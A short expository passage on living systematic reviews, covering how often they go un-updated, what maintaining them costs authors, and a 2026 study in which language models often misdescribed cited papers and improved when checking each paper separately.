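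Other medical reviews have done little better. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* describes a sample of 76 living reviews with a median of two versions each. Among those with a fixed schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, and none of the 76 carried a notice that updating had stopped. A neglected living survey could mislead readers more than an ordinary one because they expect it to be current. A living survey therefore needs a visible date for the last search and someone with time to keep updating it. In one set of pilot reviews, individual authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on the work.

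Language models could take over some of that work if people use them to check claims one at a time. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked current models whether research questions had already been studied. On 40 questions from newly accepted papers, the models described a cited paper as almost answering the question 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check each cited paper separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34. The test covered the novelty of research questions rather than the accuracy of surveys, but it suggests that an AI-written survey needs a separate check of each cited paper before anyone relies on it.
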